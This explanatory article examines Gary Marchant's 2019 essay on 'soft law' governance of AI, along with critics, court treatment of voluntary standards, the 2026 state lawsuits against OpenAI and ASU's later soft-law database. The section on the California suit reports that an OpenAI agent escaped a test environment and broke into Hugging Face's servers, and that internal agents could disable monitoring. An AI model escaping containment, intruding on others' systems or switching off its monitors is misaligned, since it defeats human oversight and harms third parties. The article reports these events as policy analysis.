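# Gary Marchant's "'Soft Law' Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (2019)

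## Why did Marchant expect soft law to govern AI first?

*"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a short essay by Gary Marchant, a law professor who directs the Center for Law, Science and Innovation at Arizona State University. Marchant expects that before governments pass binding laws on AI, engineering societies, industry groups, companies and sometimes governments themselves will govern it through codes and standards that carry no direct legal penalty, though he considers this arrangement second-best.

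The essay came out on 25 January 2019 in AI PULSE, a series on AI law and policy from UCLA's law school. UCLA Law (2019) announced the series that March with eight pieces from a 2018 workshop, and credited a gift from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that gave about $1.5 million to the school's work on advanced AI. eScholarship's usage figures for *The Program on Understanding Law, Science, and Evidence (PULSE)* show 557 requests for the essay between January and April 2025, compared with 153 for the next paper on the list.

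### The terms

Marchant defines soft law as instruments that set substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce. Examples include codes of conduct, professional guidelines, statements of principle, certification programmes and private standards (voluntary specifications from non-governmental bodies). Marchant and his frequent co-author Wendell Wallach also include what they call "process soft law", such as coding ethics into an AI system or setting up oversight within a company's board of directors. Hard law consists of statutes and regulations that a government can enforce itself.

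In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, a 2021 article for the Carnegie Council, Marchant says that soft law includes self-regulation but that governments write it too. He notes that more than a dozen governments had issued guidelines telling companies how they would like autonomous vehicles to behave.

The pacing problem is that a technology develops faster than regulators can write and revise rules for it. The governance gap is the set of risks and uses that no existing regulation covers, and the essay is about what fills that gap.

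### From slow regulation to soft law

Marchant opens with a November 2017 tweet by Elon Musk: "Got to regulate AI/robotics like we do food, drugs, aircraft & cars." Marchant notes that governments regulate those four things very differently, but his larger complaint is that such calls don't specify which aspects of AI to regulate, how to do it, or who would be in charge.

It is hard to decide who should regulate AI because it spans many industries. A regulatory agency has only the authority legislators have given it, and AI falls under many agencies with different stakeholders, so a coordinated response is hard to organise. Agencies traditionally deal with health, safety and the environment, but Marchant names several problems that fall outside every existing agency's jurisdiction: technological unemployment, relationships between humans and machines, biased algorithms and existential risk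 from a future superintelligence.

Regulation also faces a pacing problem, because even an agency with clear authority would be writing rules for systems that may well have changed by the time the rules took effect. It couldn't easily write the rules ahead of time either, since AI's risks, benefits and direction are all highly uncertain. Marchant also argues that governments are reluctant to hold back a new technology at home during a period of intense international competition, so they may not want to try.

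Marchant concludes that comprehensive regulation of AI will not arrive for some time, "except perhaps if some disaster occurs" and provokes a drastic, poorly suited response. He thinks governments should go ahead with ordinary regulation for the parts of AI that may suit it, but that this will not be enough and soft law will have to cover the rest.

Marchant expected soft law to govern AI first because it is much less constrained than government regulation. A standards body can adopt and revise a document without government rulemaking, and several bodies can try different approaches at once. Because these bodies don't depend on powers delegated by a legislature, they can address any concern the technology raises, and their documents can apply in any country. Marchant adds that the process sometimes makes stakeholders more cooperative with one another.

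Most of these advantages address one of the obstacles fairly directly, but the link to international competition seems weaker. If a government holds back because its rivals might not regulate, a voluntary code doesn't assure it that they will. The code threatens the national industry less because companies can decline to follow it, which is also its main weakness.

Marchant acknowledges that soft law has weaknesses. Without enforcement, the "good guys" comply and the "bad guys" do not. Companies can adopt a code only to look as though they are dealing with a problem. The wording is often too general for anyone to measure compliance, although he thinks some vagueness is unavoidable because the technology is so varied and changes so fast. Voluntary measures also do little to reassure the public that someone is managing the problem, which he considers an important secondary function of regulation.

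The Carnegie Council article adds a weakness of soft law that is particularly relevant to AI. Guidelines work well when every company has a reason to follow them, such as making its products compatible with everyone else's. But following AI guidelines may mean giving up profit, for example by not deploying ways to manipulate people. This is arguably the most serious weakness, since the others would matter less if companies wanted to comply. Marchant devotes the later part of the 2019 essay to two remedies: indirect enforcement by bodies such as insurers and courts, and a committee to coordinate the many competing programmes.

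### What soft law for AI looked like in 2019

Marchant could already point to a good deal of soft law for AI in 2019. He starts, half seriously, with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics from 1942, which count as soft law because they had no legal authority. South Korea's government began a robot ethics charter in 2007 but never posted a final version online.

The most substantial example came from the IEEE, a large professional society of engineers that also writes technical standards. In 2016 it began an initiative on autonomous and intelligent systems, which produced a guide called *Ethically Aligned Design*. The guide's second draft ran to more than 250 pages, covered over 120 policy, legal and ethical issues, and drew on more than 250 participants. The initiative also included fourteen standards, due by the end of 2021, on subjects such as algorithmic bias, transparency and the fail-safe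 design of autonomous systems. Marchant thought the standards were more relevant than the guide, presumably because an engineer can check a product against a standard more easily than against a principle.

Much of the other soft law consisted of general principles. The Partnership on AI, which the largest technology companies founded and which groups such as Amnesty International and UNICEF later joined, had published tenets about privacy, accountability and intelligible systems. Marchant wrote that it remained to be seen whether anything more specific would follow. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, gathered AI researchers at Asilomar in California, where geneticists had agreed voluntary research guidelines in 1975. The AI researchers agreed on 23 principles, including one that designers should be able to assure that highly autonomous systems keep to human values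 throughout their operation. California's legislature passed a resolution supporting the principles the next year. Google announced seven principles in June 2018, and Microsoft and IBM also had their own. The Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade body, used its principles to recommend more soft law, specifically voluntary standards led by industry.

Two governmental examples support the argument better, because they concern institutions that could have chosen otherwise. In April 2018 the European Commission published an AI strategy that promised draft guidelines instead of new regulation, which disappointed many members of the European Parliament. The same month a House of Lords committee in Britain rejected blanket AI-specific regulation at that stage and asked for a cross-sector ethical code. Both left legislation open as an option. The Commission said it would review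 existing legal frameworks if necessary, and the Lords committee said its code could in time become the basis for a statute. The examples therefore support Marchant's claim that soft law would come first, but they provide little evidence of how long it would last.

### How much the essay commits him to

Marchant predicts that governments will not regulate AI comprehensively in the near future and that soft law will be the default in the meantime. He recommends regulating where feasible and making soft law work better everywhere else. These claims need separate defences, because someone could accept the prediction with regret and still want to put all available effort into changing the outcome, or reject the prediction and still think that better codes are worth having.

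Marchant does not always distinguish between whether governments should regulate AI, whether they can, and whether they want to. He puts his reasons under a heading about the "unsuitability" of traditional regulation, which suggests that governments ought not to try, and he writes that regulatory systems "cannot cope" with emerging technologies. But his point about international competition concerns what governments want, which could change even if the technology did not. By 2021, the title of the Carnegie Council article described soft law as "the best way" of approaching the pacing problem, although the text still allows that people might ideally prefer hard law.

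The prediction is also hard to refute. Its time limit has no date and is variously "the next few years", "for some time", "at least in the short term" and "at the present time". Marchant (2023), in *Regulating Machine Learning*, still described most governance of AI and machine learning as a variety of soft law programmes. Four years is a reasonable length for a short term, but the essay gives no way to decide whether eight would be. Marchant also made an exception for regulation that follows a disaster, without specifying how bad the disaster has to be. And he allowed for piecemeal regulation, so any statute that falls short of "comprehensive" can be counted as consistent with the prediction.

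Marchant's broad definition of soft law is also a problem for his claim that it will fill the gap. The definition covers almost any nonbinding public statement of expectations, even a short story by Asimov. Some soft law was therefore nearly certain to exist wherever hard law did not, and the interesting question is whether it changes what anyone does. A fair test of the rest of his prediction would use his firmest time limit. If a major government passed a binding law covering AI across sectors within a few years, without a disaster to prompt it, that should count against him.

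Marchant had some basis for expecting delay. In the Carnegie Council article, he recalls discussions fifteen years earlier in which some participants insisted that only hard law could govern nanotechnology. In 2021, the United States still had no law specific to it. This example shows that the gap can last a long time, but one technology in one country is not enough to show that it usually does.

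### Nemitz and the case for binding law

Paul Nemitz makes the most developed of the calls for regulation that Marchant cites. Nemitz is a European Commission official who led the work on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. In *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence* (2018), he appeals to a constitutional rule he calls the principle of essentiality: any matter that concerns fundamental rights or is important to the state belongs in a law passed by a parliament. An ethics code lacks this democratic authority, however good its contents. An unenforceable code also cannot settle the conflicts of interest between large technology companies and the public. Marchant's own later worry about guidelines that cost companies money gives this point some support.

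Nemitz also denies that law must fall behind. Legislators can write technology-neutral rules and leave judges to interpret them as circumstances change. His example is the GDPR's concept of personal data. If AI learns to recognise people from behind by their body shape and movement, data about these features become personal data without any amendment to the regulation. He is similarly optimistic that European discrimination and consumer law will be adequate for AI, which casts some doubt on Marchant's claim that biased algorithms are outside every regulator's reach. That claim may hold better for American agencies than for European ones.

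This is a good reply to the pacing problem as it affects detailed rules, but a weaker reply to the prediction, because even a neutral law that stays relevant can take years to pass. By Nemitz's own account, the GDPR took four years to negotiate, with nearly 4,000 requests for amendments.

Marchant treats soft law as filling a gap left by slow governments. Nemitz makes a more troubling claim. He thinks companies were funding work on AI ethics and thereby delaying AI law. If he is right, soft law helps keep the gap open, and improving soft law might make matters worse by weakening the demand for a statute. Nemitz argues this mainly from the internet industry's history of resisting regulation, and he offers no direct evidence that an AI statute was coming and that ethics codes stopped it. He also accepts that ethical rules can be precursors of legal ones, which is close to Marchant's view that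 soft law sometimes hardens into regulation. They seem to disagree mostly about how often that happens when the companies concerned don't want it to.

### Does fast technology need new law at all?

In *Law Proofing the Future*, published in the Harvard Journal on Legislation, Gregory Dickinson (2026) disputes the assumption that fast-moving technology needs new laws quickly. Dickinson, who teaches law at the University of Nebraska, accepts that rulemaking is slow and cites Marchant's earlier work on the pacing problem to support this. But he argues that the general law of negligence, contract, fraud and consumer protection already applies to new inventions, and that courts can adapt it case by case.

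Marchant draws part of his evidence from history. When passenger elevators arrived in the nineteenth century, courts dealt with accidents largely by asking, as usual, whether someone had failed to take reasonable care. Legislatures then added detailed rules. Minnesota required licensed elevator operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. His longest example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to target hackers and extended ten years later to practically any machine on the internet. The law could then plausibly be read to cover employees who checked social media at work, until the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021.

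Dickinson takes the same approach to AI. If a language model produces a false and damaging statement about someone, the company's liability for defamation depends on whether it published the statement and was at fault, even though a machine composed the words. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, already enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices that covers deceptive website designs. Self-driving cars are harder because nobody may be able to say which design choice caused a crash. Courts could impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, or make the manufacturer show that it took care. They could also leave the loss with whoever suffered it, which he acknowledges can be harsh.

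If this is correct, the governance gap is smaller than Marchant suggests, because he measures it mainly by what regulatory agencies cover. Dickinson's case is strong for defective products and deceived consumers, but much weaker for the other risks on Marchant's list. A worker whose occupation disappears has usually suffered no legal wrong. Dickinson values litigation partly because it responds to known injuries, and he wants innovation to proceed until it demonstrably causes harm. That is poor protection against a superintelligent system if the first demonstrated harm is a catastrophe. He also prefers broad standards to detailed rules, which puts him surprisingly close to Nemitz. Both trust judges to keep general law up to date, though Nemitz wants parliaments to pass more of it.

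Some of Dickinson's criticisms also apply to soft law. Agencies that cannot get rules through fall back on guidance documents, which he thinks makes them less accountable. Dominant companies present their own internal procedures as "best practices", knowing that smaller competitors will struggle to match them. He also cites the Comics Code Authority, which American comic book publishers set up in 1954, after Senate hearings on juvenile delinquency, because they feared federal regulation. The code was formally voluntary, but many publishers followed it because they expected a statute if they didn't, and Dickinson thinks it stifled the medium for decades. Marchant has the opposite worry, that too few companies will obey soft law.

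## How could rules that no government enforces be made to count?

Comic book publishers kept to their voluntary code because they feared a statute. AI companies in 2019 had less reason to fear one, so Marchant looks for others who could make them comply. His candidates are company boards, universities, certifiers, business partners, insurers, funders, journals, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the courts. They would attach consequences to ignoring an existing code or private standard. Most of this indirect enforcement needs no new legislation.

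Suppose a company called Larkfield sells a household robot that carries heavy loads upstairs. Larkfield announces on its website that it follows a private safety standard, which requires manufacturers to test every software update on real stairs before releasing it. It skips the test for one update to ship before Christmas. The robot topples and breaks the leg of a customer's visiting father.

### Pressure before anyone is hurt

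Larkfield's own board is the earliest check. Marchant suggests that a board committee or a separate ethics committee could make sure a company follows the codes it has adopted. Such a committee could have held back the update, but only if it had learned about the missing test, probably from the managers who skipped it. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, alleges a failure of this kind. It alleges that in December 2022 the chief executive, Sam Altman, assured the board that a safety panel had approved many features of the forthcoming GPT-4, and that when the board asked for proof, it learned the panel had not approved some of them.

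An outside certifier could inspect Larkfield's test records and withdraw its certificate. Marchant proposes that business partners make certification a condition of doing business, so retailers could then refuse to stock the robot. This works only if someone offers certification. In *Swords and Shields* (2025), an article about self-driving cars, Marchant reports that third-party certification did not yet exist for any of the industry's private safety standards.

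Insurers have more leverage, because a company selling heavy robots can hardly operate without liability cover. Marchant proposes that insurers require a suitable risk management programme before providing cover. He says that some insurers did this for nanotechnology, citing an article he published in 2014. Larkfield's insurer could have asked to see the stair tests before renewing the policy.

The precedent shows that insurers can act in this way, but Marchant doesn't say how many did or whether the companies became safer. It is also easier for an insurer to exclude a risk it cannot estimate, and an exclusion does nothing to enforce a standard. An exclusion might make Larkfield more careful, since the company would have to pay damages itself, but the injured man might be left with a claim against a company that cannot pay.

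The other channels matter mostly for research. Universities could make compliance part of annual staff evaluations, or extend the work of the committees that already oversee biological safety. Grant-makers could make compliance a condition of funding, and journals could make it a condition of publication. These channels could have influenced Larkfield's engineers if the robot had begun as a university project, but they have little influence over a company that pays for its own research and doesn't need to publish it.

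### Standards as swords and shields

The injured man can also sue. Marchant's 2019 paper says only briefly that a company's failure to follow a voluntary standard could be evidence that it had not used reasonable care. *Swords and Shields* is in effect a long defence of that claim. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the company met the standard of care, the level of caution expected of a reasonable company. Jurors have no obvious way of knowing how a reasonable robot maker tests its software, but they can compare what Larkfield did with a published standard.

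Marchant finds that in most American jurisdictions either side in an injury case can use a voluntary standard as evidence. The injured person can point to a manufacturer's failure to comply, and the manufacturer can cite compliance as evidence of care, but neither is conclusive. A federal court in New Jersey, for example, held that a jury could conclude that stairs that did not meet a voluntary standard were not reasonably safe, though it could also find the standard unpersuasive. Courts give a standard more weight if it comes from a recognised body such as the IEEE and if the whole industry accepts it. They may exclude it if it does not address the risk that caused the injury, and the other side can always argue that it is out of date.

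Larkfield cannot use compliance with the standard as a defense, because it did not comply. The injured man's lawyer would call an engineer to explain the standard and would point to the missing test. Larkfield might reply that few of its competitors follow the standard, although its own announcement weakens that argument. It might also argue that the test would not have caught the fault. If the jury agreed, the claim based on the missing test would probably fail, even if the company had behaved very badly.

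Marchant expects standards to matter most for punitive damages, which courts add to compensation when a defendant has acted with reckless disregard for others. A company that followed the best available guidance can plausibly say that it was not reckless. A federal court in Georgia called punitive damages generally improper where a defendant had followed the relevant regulations and industry standards. Marchant writes that most states treat compliance as a presumptive defence. That may be too strong, because he cites decisions from only a handful of states, and several of those decisions only call compliance relevant evidence. Courts have also allowed punitive damages against compliant manufacturers that resisted a safer design to save money, or that knew of a remaining danger and did not warn people.

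Pennsylvania is an exception. Its Supreme Court held in *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023) that a manufacturer cannot cite compliance with industry standards as a defence against a strict-liability claim over a product's design. Such a claim is about whether the product was defective, and the court reasoned that compliance is evidence about the manufacturer's conduct. Pennsylvania still admits this evidence in negligence cases.

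The self-driving car industry shows why Marchant wants companies to have some legal protection. Several standards bodies have written safety standards for these vehicles. One standard, UL 4600, asks the manufacturer for a written safety case that identifies the hazards, argues that the vehicle avoids them and supports the argument with test results. Experts from the manufacturers helped write the standards, and the companies publicly say the standards are valuable. Yet Marchant found in 2025 that no maker of autonomous vehicles had publicly committed to following any of them. Committing would cost the companies money and bring legal responsibility, and he hopes some protection in court would make it worthwhile.

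This plan is somewhat circular. Courts give a standard more weight once the industry has adopted it, and Marchant wants to use that weight to persuade the industry to adopt it. If no manufacturer adopts the standard, each can tell a jury that it is not industry practice. Marchant raises this problem himself and suggests that courts might want to reward the companies that move first. The reputation of the standards bodies may be enough to start the process, but the lack of any public commitments is not encouraging.

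### How much is the shield worth?

*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) examined 107 American cases in which courts discussed industry standards. It found that compliance is "almost never conclusive" and that non-compliance is rarely enough by itself. Marchant also describes the sword and shield as partial, but Hurwitz and Lu are less hopeful than he is about what standards will do for AI companies. AI standards have appeared unusually early, before the industry has settled engineering practices or much experience of accidents. Hurwitz and Lu therefore doubt that courts will treat them as safe harbours, and expect them to serve mainly as material for expert witnesses.

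Much of the argument in these cases is about whether the jury should hear about a standard at all. The standard's publication date can decide this. One court refused to accept that an IEEE standard published in 1975 could by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. Companies update AI systems constantly, so similar disputes seem likely to be routine. Many AI standards also describe an organisation's procedures, such as ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI. A certificate for meeting such a standard might show that Larkfield had a process for approving updates, but not that the robot was safe on stairs.

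The survey has serious limits. Hurwitz and Lu found the cases by searching Westlaw, a legal database, and they say the sample is neither comprehensive nor large enough for econometric analysis. It covers reported decisions, so it shows little about how standards affect settlements. ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the survey from their case summaries and outlines, and they then revised it. One footnote in the article merges two cases, *Estate of Hicks v. Dana* and *Church Insurance v. Trippe*, into a single citation, so anyone relying on a particular case should look it up. The main conclusion is more reliable, because Marchant's own review of the case law supports it.

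Complete protection might be a bad idea even if courts could offer it. Ronen Avraham, who reviewed *Swords and Shields* for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, argues that car makers influence the standards and might take too little care if compliance gave them immunity. Avraham has proposed full immunity for doctors who follow approved guidelines, but his scheme makes the people who write the guidelines liable for bad ones. Marchant proposes no such liability for the IEEE. He accepts that industry experts dominate many standards committees, but thinks they usually want to improve safety and members from outside industry provide some balance. He knows the process well and has a stake in it, since he chairs an IEEE working group on how organisations should govern AI.

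### Suing over broken promises

Larkfield also told the public that it ran the tests, when it had not. Marchant proposes that the FTC use its power over deceptive practices against companies that publicly commit to a code and then fail to follow it. The FTC would not have to prove that the code represents reasonable care, only that Larkfield's claim was false.

This helps the injured man less, because he may never have seen the website. Hurwitz and Lu report that courts typically want evidence that someone relied on a voluntary commitment, or that it increased the risk, before they turn it into a legal duty. But they describe one case quite close to Larkfield's, in which a court allowed expert opinion that a manufacturer had promoted its product as meeting a standard without testing whether it did. The court treated this as relevant to both negligence and warranty.

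State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws, and two of them sued OpenAI in 2026. The Florida Attorney General filed first, on 1 June, and also named Altman as a defendant. Florida alleges that both falsely assured the public that ChatGPT was safe and had gone through adequate safety testing. Under Florida law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, to their detriment. The state wants up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, plus damages and court orders.

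Some of the allegations concern specific commitments. Florida alleges that Altman pledged 20% of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on the risk that AI might turn against humanity, and that the team received only 1% to 2%. It also alleges that OpenAI spent one week evaluating its GPT-4o model so it could launch a day before Google's competing release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing dangerous models, required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems.

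Marchant's proposal needs measurable promises like these, but Florida includes them only as background to its case. The statements it lists as deceptive are broader, such as the claim that safety is a core part of OpenAI's mission. Perhaps this is because few people choose a chatbot because of a computing budget, so it would be hard to show that the broken pledge misled them. Florida relies on OpenAI's own statements throughout and cites no private standard from an outside body.

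California sued OpenAI on 16 November, after one of the company's agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The summary in Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also mentions "deceptive safety claims". The case therefore relies partly on broken public promises, but it also rests on a claim of public nuisance, which concerns the danger itself. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its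 safeguards since the incident. The states would have to prove the allegations in both suits.

### What indirect enforcement can't reach

If the states win, companies will learn that safety promises can be expensive. They might respond by keeping their promises, promising less, or replacing a figure such as 20% with a statement too vague to test. Larkfield could have avoided the deception claim by saying nothing. California's suit might also discourage openness, because Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports, including its discovery that agents inside the company could disable monitoring.

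A company that makes no promises can still be sued for negligence and failure to warn, which Florida also alleges against OpenAI. Customers and insurers may also insist on a commitment. But under deception law alone, a company is better off promising less. Marchant's liability shield would give companies a reason to promise more, though probably a weak one if Hurwitz and Lu are right about how courts treat compliance.

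The strongest channels for enforcing soft law get their force from hard law or the courts. The FTC enforces a statute. A business partner's contract matters partly because a judge will uphold it, and insurers care about safety standards largely because their customers can lose lawsuits. Indirect enforcement therefore works best where general law already covers the harm. Soft law supplies the detail, such as how to test a robot on stairs, which is useful when regulators cannot write it fast enough.

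Marchant wanted soft law to cover risks that no agency deals with. He most needs indirect enforcement there, but it seems to be weakest for some of those risks. Courts have some reach over one of his examples, relationships between humans and machines. In May 2025 a federal court let the main claims proceed in a wrongful-death suit over a minor's relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. Hurwitz and Lu note reports of a settlement in January 2026, which would leave appeal courts no chance to clarify the law. Technological unemployment is still mostly beyond the courts' reach, so a code on the subject would depend on company boards, business partners and goodwill.

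### A committee to coordinate the codes

An insurer or a judge who wants to enforce soft law has to decide which code to use. Marchant thought AI already had a confusing number of codes in 2019. A company would struggle to tell where they overlapped or conflicted, and which risks none of them covered.

He and Wendell Wallach had proposed a remedy in a 2015 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Their Governance Coordinating Committee (GCC) would not write rules or replace the organisations that do. Marchant compares it to an orchestra conductor who keeps the players aware of one another. He gives it seven functions:

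- collecting information about all significant governance programmes and proposals in one place
- analysing them for gaps, overlaps and inconsistencies
- giving early warning of problems that no programme covers
- scoring programmes on their metrics and on how well they meet their stated goals
- providing a forum where stakeholders can discuss ideas and produce recommendations
- acting as a trusted source of information for the media, the public and scholars
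- bringing interested parties together to negotiate a programme for a problem that nobody has addressed

Most of this work involves information. Scoring comes closest to enforcement, because a retailer or insurer could use the scores to decide which certificate to ask for. Scores might also help courts choose between competing standards. In *Swords and Shields*, Marchant asks whether judges should prefer the most widely adopted standard or the most stringent, and leaves the question open. But the committee would have less authority than a conductor, because a standards body could ignore a low score or decline an invitation to negotiate.

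Safety standards for self-driving cars provide some evidence that coordination can happen without a committee. Marchant describes the main ones as fitting together like pieces of a jigsaw puzzle. But coordinating them was probably easier, since a few engineering bodies were working on one kind of machine, while the codes for AI in general come from governments, companies and charities with very different aims.

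Marchant also leaves basic questions about the GCC unanswered, including who would fund it, who would work for it, what its charter would say and how it would stay credible as an "honest broker". Its credibility would depend partly on who funded it. The companies best able to pay for the committee run some of the programmes it would be scoring, and government money might bring back some of the political constraints that soft law is supposed to avoid. Four years after the original proposal, the GCC was still a plan. Marchant reported preparations for an international conference to discuss and possibly create a global committee for AI.

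## Where does the essay fit in Marchant's work at Arizona State?

Marchant developed most of the essay's ideas about a decade earlier for nanotechnology. After 2019, he and his colleagues studied more systematically how well soft law had worked, and much of what they found was discouraging. He still thought soft law was necessary, but he paid more attention to enforcement and eventually turned to state legislatures for help.

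### Nanotechnology

In the Carnegie Council podcast *Approches non contraignantes de la gouvernance de l'IA* (2021), Marchant recalled attending an off-the-record meeting in the mid-2000s at which American federal agencies discussed how to regulate nanotechnology. Every agency said it would rely mainly on soft law and existing regulation for about ten years, because it couldn't write new rules until it had definitions and ways of measuring the materials. Marchant called this "a wake-up call".

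Defining nanotechnology was itself a serious obstacle to regulating it. Marchant (2010) pointed out in his slides *Risk Management of Nanotechnology* that most definitions relied at least partly on size, such as 1 to 100 nanometres. But almost all materials contain some particles that small, so a regulator would have to decide whether a product counted when 1%, 10% or 50% of its particles were in that range. Regulators also had too little data to set limits based on health risks or to weigh costs against benefits.

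The slides drew on a 2008 paper Marchant wrote with Douglas Sylvester and Kenneth Abbott, which recommended incremental and cooperative oversight. They already listed most of the obstacles to regulation and most of the advantages of soft law that appear in the 2019 essay, and included the idea that governments could gradually "harden" soft law into formal regulation. This overlap suggests that Marchant had found a real pattern, but it also means he designed much of the argument for a technology whose main risks were to health and the environment.

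He originally put more emphasis on improving regulation itself. In *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?* (2009), Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott blamed the pacing problem on institutions as well as fast technology. Congress might not revisit a law for decades, and agencies had to complete many analyses before issuing a rule, which a court might then overturn. They suggested putting expiry dates in laws or requiring regular reviews. They also concluded from surveys that the public would not trust nanotechnology without formal government regulation.

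The same article warned against treating a new technology more harshly than older ones. In 2006 dozens of people in Germany complained of injuries after inhaling a bathroom cleaner called Magic Nano, and some activist groups demanded a moratorium on nanotechnology. The German government then announced that the cleaner contained no nanotechnology. Episodes like this probably influenced Marchant's 2019 warning about a poorly suited response to an AI disaster.

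In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) extended the pacing problem to emerging technologies in general. The book's premise is that technology has accelerated while legal and ethical oversight has slowed. Marchant's chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, covered the legal side.

The following year, Abbott, Marchant and Corley's *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology* (2012) reviewed eleven soft law programmes in the United States, the European Union and internationally. Many involved only shallow commitments, and none did much monitoring or gave companies strong incentives to comply.

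One of the better programmes was the Nano Risk Framework, a six-step process for assessing a material's risks from production to disposal. The chemical company DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense released it in 2007 and promoted it with training sessions. People downloaded it about 10,000 times, and in 2011 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) based a standard on it. But there was little public information about whether it had changed what companies did.

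CENARIOS, a European certification scheme developed in 2006, looked stricter because an outside certifier audited companies before they could use the label. Abbott and colleagues found no public developments in the scheme after 2008. A likely reason is the lack of incentives they saw in all eleven programmes. The scheme's promoters said that certification would significantly reduce a company's liability risks, but they could not guarantee that courts would agree.

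Marchant suggested liability and insurance as incentives in a 2014 article, whose abstract appears in CRPG's *Soft Law for Nanotechnology* (2014). A company that joined a voluntary programme could use its participation to defend itself in court, and one that declined would be more vulnerable. Eleven years later, he applied this idea, the main one in *Swords and Shields*, to self-driving cars.

### Lessons from four technologies

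After the AI essay, Marchant's centre began a three-stage project on the past, present and future of soft law. The first stage produced a special issue of the law journal *Jurimetrics*. In it, Diana Bowman wrote about nanotechnology, Yvonne Stevens about the life sciences, Cary Coglianese about environmental technology and Adam Thierer about information and communications technology (ASU News, *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law*). In *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance*, Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas (2020) then drew conclusions for AI.

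Marchant summarised the four histories as "a really mixed record", with some successes and many failures. His colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez said in the Carnegie Council podcast that successful programmes had relied on one of three incentives. Some organisations complied with a government's stated expectations because they thought a law would follow. Some industries wrote their own rules to avoid a law. Other participants gained something directly, such as a better reputation or protection from lawsuits.

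American video game companies had the second incentive. They created the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which labels games, so that Congress would not impose its own labels. It probably also helped that anyone could see whether a game had a label. Stem cell researchers have the third incentive, because they need to publish and leading journals refuse to publish those who do not follow agreed guidelines.

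Where these incentives were missing, Marchant said, some companies publicly supported a programme and then ignored it. Programmes also did worse when a company's top executives were not committed to them. He wants to apply these lessons to AI, but the stem cell example doesn't apply well to companies that can make money from a model without publishing anything about it.

### The database of 634 programmes

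For the second stage, the researchers built a database of AI soft law. They included a programme if it met their definition of soft law, dealt with the governance or management of AI, and came out by the end of 2019. They found 634, the earliest from 2001. *Soft law 2.0*, an article about the project on the AI policy website of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, explains that they recorded 14 variables for each programme and labelled its text with up to 93 themes and sub-themes. It divides the programmes as follows:

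| Type | Programmes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations or strategies | 344 | 54.3% |
| Principles | 158 | 24.9% |
| Standards | 60 | 9.5% |
| Professional guidelines or codes of conduct | 23 | 3.6% |
| Partnerships | 21 | 3.3% |
| Certification or voluntary programmes | 16 | 2.5% |
| Voluntary moratoria or bans | 12 | 1.9% |

Gutierrez and Marchant report in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* that the public sector created about 36% of the programmes. In Europe, governments acting alone produced 51% of the programmes and companies acting alone produced about 1%. In the United States, governments and companies each produced just under a quarter. These figures support Marchant's point that soft law is much more than industry regulating itself.

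Only about 30% of the programmes in the database had any publicly stated means of enforcement or implementation. Marchant had complained in 2019 that soft law lacked enforcement, and the database shows how common that problem was. It also suggests that his remedy would have been hard to apply, because an insurer or court needs something specific to check, and standards and certification programmes made up only 12% of the total. Some professional guidelines may also be specific enough, but there were few of them.

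About 90% of the programmes in the database date from 2017 to 2019, and only 20 date from 2001 to 2014. Gutierrez and Marchant also call soft law the most common form of AI governance. They may be right, but the database cannot establish this because it excludes statutes and regulations.

The claim that soft law fills the governance gap has a similar difficulty. The most frequent theme, with 815 passages, was education and the displacement of labour. Although this looks encouraging because Marchant had listed technological unemployment among the problems that no agency covered, the theme combines two subjects. A government's plan to train more programmers would presumably count towards it, and even a passage about job losses might not help anyone keep a job.

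The researchers coded only the programmes' texts, so they cannot tell whether companies followed the programmes, or whether the 30% with a published enforcement mechanism did better than the rest. Gutierrez acknowledged that some organisations might have enforcement mechanisms they never published, so the 30% figure is a better measure of what outsiders could check than of what organisations enforced. He also said the search focused mainly on English-language programmes, although the team used Google Translate for some others.

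### Soft Law 2.0

The project's response was "Soft Law 2.0", which Marchant and Gutierrez (2023) presented in a law journal as an "agile and effective" approach to governing AI. The basic idea, explained in the OECD article, is that whoever writes a programme should include incentives and mechanisms from the start. Incentives are reasons to comply, such as getting insurance or avoiding a stricter law, and mechanisms are ways to put the programme into practice.

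The researchers sort mechanisms in two ways. Internal mechanisms use an organisation's own resources, while external ones depend on third parties. Levers are actions or tools, and roles are the people who carry them out. Suppose Larkfield, the robot maker that skipped a stair test, had adopted a better-designed programme:

- An internal lever could be a procedure that blocks any software update without a test record.
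- An internal role could be a senior engineer with responsibility for stopping the release.
- An external lever could be an inspection of the records by an outside certifier.
- An external role could be an independent committee that supervises the programme.

The mechanisms would have made it harder to skip the test by accident. But they might not have helped if Larkfield's executives wanted to ship before Christmas and could overrule the engineer, so the incentives matter too.

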